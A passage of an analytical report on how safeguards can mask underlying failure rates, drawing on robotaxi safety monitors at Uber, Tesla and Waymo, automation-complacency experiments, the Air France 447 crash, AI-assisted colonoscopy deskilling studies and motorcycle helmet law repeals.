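Uber collected some of the missing information. When an operator took over, the tablet displayed two icons for marking the event as potentially hazardous or not. A count of the hazardous takeovers could have partly corrected for the masking, as long as the company allowed for takeovers that had prevented nothing. In one of the 37 recorded incidents, the takeover led to a crash when the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

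### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. According to TechSpot, the monitors had a kill switch and could override the system. Tesla began removing them on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Withdrawal was slow at first. In March, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) reported that only one car was running without a monitor.

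The fleet grew quickly in the summer. By July 22, Tesla was citing more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September, the total was close to 3.2 million kilometres, or about two million miles, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

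Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Motorhead counted 19 robotaxi crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without one in these filings through September 2026. Two of the crashes with a monitor and one of those without caused injuries.

### Where "one crash per 57,000 miles" comes from

Commentators judged the robotaxis by their record with monitors before there was much unmonitored driving to examine. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January. TechSpot compared a similar figure with the rate for human drivers, which is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after a correction for unreported crashes.

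The mileage is the weakest part of the estimate. Fortune used about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, whereas Electrek estimated about 500,000 miles by the same month from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. With the nine crashes reported by then, Fortune's figure gives one crash per 78,000 miles and Electrek's gives one per 56,000. If "paid" miles exclude trips without passengers, they leave out miles on which a car could also crash.

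By Fortune's numbers, the crash rate also rose suddenly, from nine crashes in the first 700,000 miles to five in roughly the next 100,000, or one per 20,000 miles. The cars may have become much worse in December, but an underestimate of that winter's mileage or bad luck would produce the same result. With only 14 crashes, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash for the overall rate, even if the mileage is exactly right.

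The comparison with human drivers is also unreliable because Tesla's filings include minor collisions that a person might never report to the police, such as a car hitting a fixed object at 9 mph without injuring anyone. Outsiders also couldn't tell which crashes were the robotaxi's fault, because Tesla had redacted the description of every crash as of February, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

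### Why the monitored rate can't predict the unmonitored one

Suppose the estimate is right and cars with monitors crash once every 57,000 miles. If the monitors prevent half of all crashes, the cars alone would crash once every 28,500 miles. If the monitors prevent nine in ten, the cars alone would crash once every 5,700 miles. The crash filings fit either case, because they do not record how often monitors prevented a crash.

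The filings since January give a direct measurement of driving without monitors:

| Driving | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to November 2025 | 9 | 500,000 (Electrek) to 700,000 (Fortune) | 56,000 to 78,000 |
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (Fortune) | 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million (Motorhead) | About 83,000 |

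The total crash rate was lower after the monitors left, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence against the simplest prediction from masking, that removing a safeguard makes visible harm rise sharply.

However, the monitors may still have prevented crashes. A monitor can do little about a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two such crashes, the only ones involving unmonitored cars in a filing that covered mid-June to mid-July. If most crashes are like these, removing the monitors would barely change the total, even if they had been preventing nearly all the crashes that the software would otherwise have caused. A fair comparison would count only crashes that a monitor could have prevented.

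Tesla also had more time to improve the software before most of the unmonitored driving, and it could choose which cars and trips to run without monitors. If it began with the easiest ones, the low rate partly reflects that choice. The 19 monitored crashes in Motorhead's count can't be turned into a crash rate for comparison, because some happened after mid-January, when the mileage estimates for monitored driving end.

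The crash rate also seems to have changed within the unmonitored period, falling even as the number of crashes rose. Motorhead describes a surge in crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage grew faster, and Tesla's figures imply roughly one crash per 50,000 miles up to the end of July and one per 100,000 in August and September. These estimates are rough because Tesla gave its summer total on July 22 rather than at the end of the month. Neither period covers enough miles to show how often the cars would kill someone, as US roads see only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

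### Monitors who are no longer in the car

A remote operator can still drive a robotaxi that has no monitor on board. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering the Tesla, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. But Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five.

Remote driving is another safeguard, so the crash record of cars without monitors reflects the remote operators as well as the software. These operators may prevent crashes by taking over when the software gets stuck, and they sometimes cause crashes themselves. We cannot predict the effect of withdrawing them from the current crash rate, for the same reason that we could not predict the effect of removing the monitors from the earlier record. A passenger who sees an empty front seat may assume that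 the software handles every situation alone, though nobody appears to have asked passengers what they believe.

Crashes with test drivers aboard also complicate the figures. Tesla's Cybercab, which lacks a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals, entered service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Two months later, headlines reported that it had crashed eight times. According to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report from Webtekno, four of the crashes happened on driverless duty at about 5 mph or less, and both crashes with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a test driver aboard. Someone who took all eight as evidence about driverless taxis would overestimate both the number and the severity of their crashes.

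### A company with a longer driverless record

Waymo, Tesla's larger rival, has offered driverless rides to the public around Phoenix since October 2020 and publishes the distance its cars cover without a human driver. An analyst can therefore calculate the crash rate per driverless mile without guessing how many crashes a monitor prevented. According to EVXL, Waymo's crash reports also typically include the car's speed and direction and who initiated contact. With those details, the analyst can separate crashes the software might have avoided from those it could not.

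These records allow comparisons with human drivers in the same places. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a study in which robotaxis were safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. Remote driving is also less of a problem for interpreting Waymo's data. In more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had filed since 2021, Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving.

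## Pilots and doctors after automation is taken away

In a laboratory, researchers can automate part of a task, switch the automation off and count how many faults people then miss. Psychologists have done this since at least the early 1990s, often with simulated cockpits. Evidence from real work is scarcer and harder to interpret. Nobody can rerun the Tempe crash, for example, with a second operator in the car. Two other prominent cases are an Air France flight that crashed in 2009 and four Polish clinics where doctors started using AI on some days and then found fewer precancerous growths than before on the days they worked without it.

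### Watching gauges that a computer also watches

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people do several jobs at once in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The computer missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at the same laboratory, had already described what appears to be the first of the later paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a malfunction pushed a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. When the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant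 had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

| Group | Malfunctions the computer caught | Malfunctions left to the participant, per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable reliability | Alternated between the two levels every ten minutes | 2 or 7 |

People in the variable group were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while people in the constant groups caught only about a third. The gap was statistically significant by the second ten-minute block and grew over the two-hour experiment.

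People with the better computer did not become the most complacent, although the arithmetic of masking suggests they should have, since the computer worked like a safeguard with a known catch rate and they saw the fewest failures. The two constant groups performed about equally badly, though with six people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. A change in reliability seems to have mattered more than how high the reliability was. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people settle early on a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way.

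The researchers shut the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes. The constant groups then caught more malfunctions than before but still fewer than the variable group. Some of their inattention therefore continued during those 20 minutes without automation.

It is less clear that anyone held a false belief. The researchers had told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and needed supervision. In the other 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability varied or not. This suggests that people with all three jobs gave the gauges less attention so they could do the other two. They may have done so because they believed the computer would handle malfunctions, but the published results cover what people detected, not how many malfunctions they expected the computer to miss.

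Short periods of automation may do no lasting harm to manual performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the computer for ten, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained loss of performance after participants returned to manual control.

### Why better automation can make takeovers harder

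In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then calculated rank correlations between the amount of automation and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. People performed better with more automation while it worked (an average correlation of 0.51). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse (−0.34).

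Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those showed the decline. The harm seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. If this carries over to AI, a programmer would cope better with losing a tool that highlights suspicious commands than with losing one that decides which commands to block. But the correlations reflect only the direction and statistical significance of each result, so they do not show how much worse people performed. Jamieson and Skraaning, who examined the findings from complex work environments, also question whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance.

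Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why such a trade-off was likely. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Failures tend to come in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so the most reliable systems may need the most training. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never acquire.

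### Air France 447 and the loss of stall protection

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers normally follow rules that Airbus calls normal law, under which they override any command that would take the aircraft beyond certain limits. These include limits on how steeply the aircraft can pitch and bank, but the most important limit in this accident was on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In normal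 law, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the computers will keep the wing just short of a stall.

These safeguards depend on reliable airspeed readings. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law, which still limited the load on the airframe but no longer limited the angle of attack, pitch or bank. The stall warning still worked, but pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft.

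| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the copilot at the controls takes over and pulls the nose up |
| Seconds later | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| From 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections" |
| Next half minute | The other copilot says the aircraft is climbing and repeatedly asks his colleague to descend |
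| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling back |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns from his rest; the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| About 2:13:40 | The copilot flying says he has been pulling all the way back for some time |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The cockpit display showed the crew a message that the protections were gone, and one copilot read part of it aloud. But nobody on the recording mentioned the stall warning or identified the stall.

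The warning was misleading after the first minute and a half. Below 60 knots of measured airspeed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the airspeed readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who took silence as a sign of safety, as some readers did with untagged headlines, would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose was dangerous.

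The BEA concluded that inappropriate control inputs had destabilized the aircraft, that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for handling it, and that they never diagnosed the stall. It also cited a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

The investigators offered only possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning. The pilots may have had difficulty recognizing alternate law and understanding that it left the aircraft without stall protection. They may also have rarely heard the warning in training, taken its first brief soundings for a false alarm, or confused the stall with flying too fast. The copilot may have kept the nose up partly because of the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's inputs.

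The recordings do not show why the copilot pulled back. He may have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which would explain his inputs, since full back stick is survivable in normal law. He may instead have been startled and thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or he may have been following the flight director. The other copilot's words show only that he had read the message, not that he understood what it meant for the controls.

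### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The clinics installed the AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept performing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with ones from the three months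 before the AI was installed. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

| Period | Examinations | Examinations with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics.

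The doctors found no more adenomas with the AI on than before they started using it, although randomized trials suggest that such systems raise the detection rate by about eight points. Regular use of the AI may have made the doctors worse, with the AI then making up about half the loss. Or something unrelated, such as a change in patients, may have lowered the rates both with and without the AI in early 2022. Even the three-point gap between AI on and AI off is small enough to be due to chance, so these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

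If the first explanation is right, Budzyń and colleagues suggest, AI may have looked better in the trials than it was because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before in each trial.

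The doctors showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before the AI was introduced and in eight patients examined without it afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### Objections to the Polish study

The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said doctors might have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years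 of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

The study can't rule out hurried examinations, because the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou considers this an important gap and adds that the paper is unclear about whether the trial randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

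The patients also changed, with their median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share of women from 62% to 55%. Budzyń and colleagues note that the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. But the lower age would tend to reduce the rate, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in only 15% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age by dividing patients into those two groups, which leaves out age differences within each group. For more than a third of the patients, they also did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

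The two clinics that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, one of them from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. They respond to other explanations by saying that they adjusted for the patient differences they could measure and chose a short period in which experienced doctors were unlikely to change for other reasons.

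The researchers became more cautious as the debate went on. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, the journal that had published the study printed several letters about it, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). In their reply, the Polish team described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

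Van de Sande and colleagues accept the finding but dispute what it means. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. The argument is reasonable, but a patient examined without AI still depends on the skill the doctor now practises less.

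### Later studies in Norway and Japan

No one has repeated the Polish study exactly. The closest test of a real withdrawal is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, which does not require laboratory analysis.

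| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The inexperienced doctors' rate appears to have stayed above its starting point, but their later patients were older, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment.

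This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not helped them find more growths, so they may never have relied on it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The group's examinations in the last phase also took place, on average, 17 months later than those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

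Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. The effect may therefore fade once AI is withdrawn permanently. If so, a safeguard that comes and goes could cause more trouble than one that ends on a fixed date. That is conjecture, and it fits poorly with the laboratory result that people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing.

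A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors also alternated between examinations with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations at one centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. Learning over those three years could again have offset a loss.

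In the Japanese study, doctors unexpectedly found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. If so, that difference could also have affected the study's finding that doctors kept their skills.

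*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. The review lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in patients as explanations that have not been ruled out. A real decline in Poland is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and the later studies give little reason to expect the same decline everywhere.

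### From medical aids to AI safeguards

The colonoscopy software assisted doctors without blocking or limiting anything, and they could see whether it was on. The researchers counted the patients in whom doctors found adenomas, but did not ask what the doctors believed about the AI or about their own ability without it. Even if AI caused the whole decline, every doctor might have understood the software accurately.

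The finding is most relevant to safeguards that share a job with a person. If a classifier flags dangerous commands from a coding agent while a programmer also reads them, the programmer may come to read less carefully, as the people in the gauge experiment did, and may continue to do so for a while after the developer removes the classifier. By contrast, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison is not doing a task that its user would otherwise practise, so the user will not have lost a skill when the refusal is removed. The user may still be wrong about what the chatbot can do, but the colonoscopy studies provide no evidence on that.

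Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Whether this expectation persists after the support ends is a separate question, and it matters most for people who don't know the support is gone.

Aids can also mislead the people who supervise doctors. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) reports on an editorial warning that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed. This is a form of masking in which the aid hides a person's weakness rather than a system's. If a trainee misses 30% of growths and the software catches half of those, the hospital sees a miss rate of 15%. A supervisor who certifies the trainee on that record will overestimate how well the trainee performs alone, even if both understand the software perfectly.

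In the next trial of this kind, researchers could ask doctors and their supervisors, before switching off the AI, to predict the detection rate without it. Comparing these predictions with the actual rate would measure their errors and add little work to the trial.

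## Risk compensation and the repeal of motorcycle helmet laws

In the gauge experiment, some people remained partly inattentive after the researchers switched the automation off. The theory of risk compensation predicts instead that people who lose a protection become more careful. Many US states have repealed laws that required every motorcycle rider to wear a helmet, which allows a large test of the theory. Riders who stopped wearing helmets could have compensated by slowing down or drinking less. The records suggest they did so only a little, if at all.

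### What each theory predicts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that the rules protected people inside cars, but that more pedestrians and others outside them died.

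Peltzman argued that safety equipment makes an accident less harmful to the driver, who may then drive faster or less carefully. In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he reported evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Other researchers disputed the finding. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants, whereas Peltzman relied on trends in published death totals. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour.

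The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. In his account, people take more risks when the risk they perceive is below that level and fewer when it is above, so a safety device has no lasting effect on accidents unless it changes the level they accept.

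The two theories differ on how much more carefully a rider will ride after giving up a helmet. According to Temple University's *The Effect of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws on Behavior* (2019), helmets reduce the risk of death by 37%. If that holds for each crash, a rider without a helmet is 59% more likely to die in one (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59). To offset the extra danger, the rider would have to crash 37% less often. Peltzman's reasoning predicts some extra caution, but the amount depends on how strongly riders respond to the greater expected harm from a crash. Wilde's theory predicts that riders will become careful enough to offset all of the extra danger once they perceive the risk correctly.

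### Helmet use and deaths after repeal

Arkansas repealed its helmet law for most adult riders in August 1997, Texas in September 1997 and Florida in July 2000. The figures come from two studies done for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA: *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) and *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida* (Ulmer and Northrup, 2005).

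| State and period | Helmet use | Deaths per year | Registered motorcycles | Deaths per 10,000 motorcycles | Rise expected if nobody rode differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1996 and 1998 | 97% to 52% | 19 to 23 | 16,490 to 21,070 | 11.5 to 10.9 (−5%) | 26% |
| Texas, 1996 and 1998 | 97% to 66% | 101 to 132 | 148,815 to 149,175 | 6.8 to 8.8 (+30%) | 18% |
| Florida, 30 months before and after repeal | Nearly 100% to 53% | 181 to 280 | 219,486 to 293,393 | 8.2 to 9.5 (+16%) | 9% to 28% |

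The Arkansas and Texas deaths exclude passengers. The last column is based on the assumptions that helmets prevent 37% of deaths in crashes and that riders crash as often as before repeal. Florida has a range because, while the law was in force, about a third of its riders wore novelty helmets that did not meet federal standards. If those helmets gave no protection, no one died because riders stopped wearing them.

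The figures from Arkansas and Texas are weak evidence about Wilde's theory, though Arkansas appears to fit it and Texas appears to contradict it. The Arkansas numbers are so small that they are consistent with anything from a 48% fall to a 74% rise. The Texas numbers are consistent with a rise of anywhere from 1% to 69%, and the size of the rise depends on the choice of 1996 as the starting point, when the state's death rate was at its lowest since 1991. The rate in 1998 was only about 10% higher than the average for 1993 to 1996.

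The Florida numbers are larger but also hard to interpret. Ulmer and Northrup calculated that growth in registrations alone would have raised deaths from 181 a year to 242. They compared this with the 301 deaths in 2002 and reported an excess of 24%. But 242 is an average for the whole period after repeal. Actual deaths averaged 280 a year over that period, an excess of 16%. The national death rate per motorcycle also rose 13% over similar years, so part of Florida's rise probably had nothing to do with the repeal. Deaths in the state had started to climb in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect.

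Ulmer and Northrup also fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths, allowing for registrations. They estimated that deaths rose by 9.1 a month in Florida from the date of repeal, and found no significant change in neighbouring Georgia, which kept its law. Similar models showed increases in Texas, Kentucky and Louisiana, but not in Arkansas.

The drop in helmet use can't explain all of the rise in motorcycle deaths in Florida. The law still required riders under 21 to wear helmets, yet deaths in that group rose from 35 in the three years before 2000 to 101 in the three years after it. Even if every young rider had worn a helmet before and none did afterwards, deaths would have risen by only 59%. More young people must have been riding, or riding more dangerously.

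Michigan repealed its helmet law for most adults in April 2012. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the year before the repeal with the year after. Among riders in crashes, helmet use fell from 93.7% to 71.1%, but the share who died barely changed, from 117 of 3,594 to 116 of 3,641. If helmets reduce the risk of death in a crash by the same 37%, the drop in helmet use should have raised that share by about 13%. The study was too small to detect such a rise, since its margin of error is about 25% in either direction.

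In Michigan, the share of riders treated at trauma centres who had head injuries rose from 43.4% to 49.6%. The death rate among riders who crashed with a helmet on fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, probably because some of the most reckless riders had stopped wearing helmets. Helmet use among drunk riders who crashed fell from 84% to 45%.

### Why a rise in deaths can hide some caution

The number of deaths depends on how much people ride, how often they crash and how often a crash kills them. Riding without a helmet makes a crash more likely to kill, while riders who compensate for the risk would ride less or crash less often. If riders who gave up helmets crashed 20% less often, their deaths would rise by 27% instead of 59%. Someone who looked only at the death count would not see that these riders had become more careful, even though their caution had offset about half the added danger.

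Crash counts would be better evidence of whether riders compensate for risk, but the number of injured riders is a fair substitute. According to a federal study that Preusser and colleagues cite, helmets prevent 35% of deaths but only 9% of injuries of any kind. If the number of crashes stayed the same, injuries should therefore barely change when riders stop wearing helmets.

If Texas riders had fully compensated for the added danger, they would have crashed about 15% less often, and injuries per registered motorcycle would have fallen by about 13%. The injury rate rose by 2% between 1996 and 1998, but the 1998 rate was 4% below the average for 1994 to 1996. Depending on the baseline, riders offset between almost none and a little under half of the added danger.

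Arkansas ambulance records support the same conclusion. The number of injured riders per registered motorcycle fell by about 3% between 1996 and 1998, while head injuries per motorcycle rose by about 39%. In Florida, injuries per motorcycle fell by 1% between 1999 and 2001, after falling by 4% to 9% a year in the years just before. If riders had become much more careful, injuries should have fallen faster than before.

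But registrations are an imperfect measure of riding. Nationally, the average motorcycle covered 2,645 miles in 1998 and 1,909 in 2002. If Florida followed that pattern, an unchanged injury rate per motorcycle means that injuries per mile rose. Registrations also grew after several of the repeals, perhaps because some people had stayed off motorcycles to avoid wearing a helmet. Inexperienced new riders could have raised the crash rate while established riders became more cautious.

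Louisiana restored its helmet law in 2004, five years after repealing it. According to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*, the death rate did not return to its earlier level, which again suggests that the original rise had causes besides lower helmet use.

### Direct evidence on how people ride

Changes in riders' speed, following distance, drinking, traffic offences and distance travelled would show compensation more directly than deaths do. Ideally, researchers would record these for the same riders before and after repeal. None of the repeal studies did, though Michigan's crash reports provide some indirect evidence. The average speed limit where riders crashed fell slightly after the repeal, from 45.6 to 44.8 mph, but the speed limit is a poor measure of how fast riders were going. The share of crashing riders who were drunk did not fall.

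Investigators in Los Angeles in the 1970s and in Thailand around 2000 reconstructed almost 2,000 motorcycle crashes, most of them from evidence collected within minutes of the crash. Riders with helmets had not been going faster than riders without them. In Los Angeles, helmeted riders were also no more likely to have caused the crash, once the investigators separated riders who had been drinking from those who had not. But the riders with helmets and the riders without them were different people, and those who choose to wear helmets may be more careful to begin with.

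Some evidence even suggests that helmet laws make people ride more carefully. *Offsetting or Enhancing Behavior* (Lee, 2015) analysed 33 years of state data and estimated that the laws reduced crashes by 18.4% to 31.9%. A helmet can't prevent a crash, so Lee attributed the decrease to safer riding. In a later analysis of individual crashes, Lee (2016) found that riders who wore helmets because the law required it were 4.2 percentage points less likely to receive a traffic citation.

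Helmet laws might reduce crashes because some motorcyclists believe helmets block their view and endanger the neck. These riders may feel less safe with a helmet on and slow down. In that case, they are compensating for what they believe about the helmet, and they might speed up when they take it off. But a helmet law could also reduce crashes by discouraging people from riding, without changing how anyone rides.

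In *Risk Compensation*, Messiah and colleagues filmed 587 cyclists in Bordeaux and found that men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without one. Women rode at about the same speed either way. The researchers had given free helmets to some participants at random, but Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, object that the study focused on who wore a helmet rather than who was given one. Men who planned to ride fast may have been more likely to wear one.

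Schleinitz et al. (2018) fitted sensors and cameras to the bicycles of 76 people. Participants wore helmets more often on longer trips, and trip length was related to speed. After the researchers controlled for trip length, wearing a helmet made no significant difference to speed.

Speed may also be a poor measure of caution. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, describes an experiment in which a higher penalty for accidents sharply reduced their number but did not change the speeds people chose. Participants must have become careful in some other way. This experiment resembles the loss of a protection more closely than most road studies do, but losing points or money in an experiment is a poor substitute for injury.

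### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still be steered. In the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. They were testing Wilde's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*).

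Taxis with and without anti-lock brakes had similar overall crash rates. *Risk homeostasis*, an encyclopedia article, reports a slightly higher rate over three years for the taxis with anti-lock brakes. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between drivers who chose their own cars. The researchers also identified six ways drivers could have cancelled the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer. But they collected the accident data in 1981–83 and the data on behaviour and attitudes in 1985–86, so the behaviour they recorded may not explain the earlier crashes.

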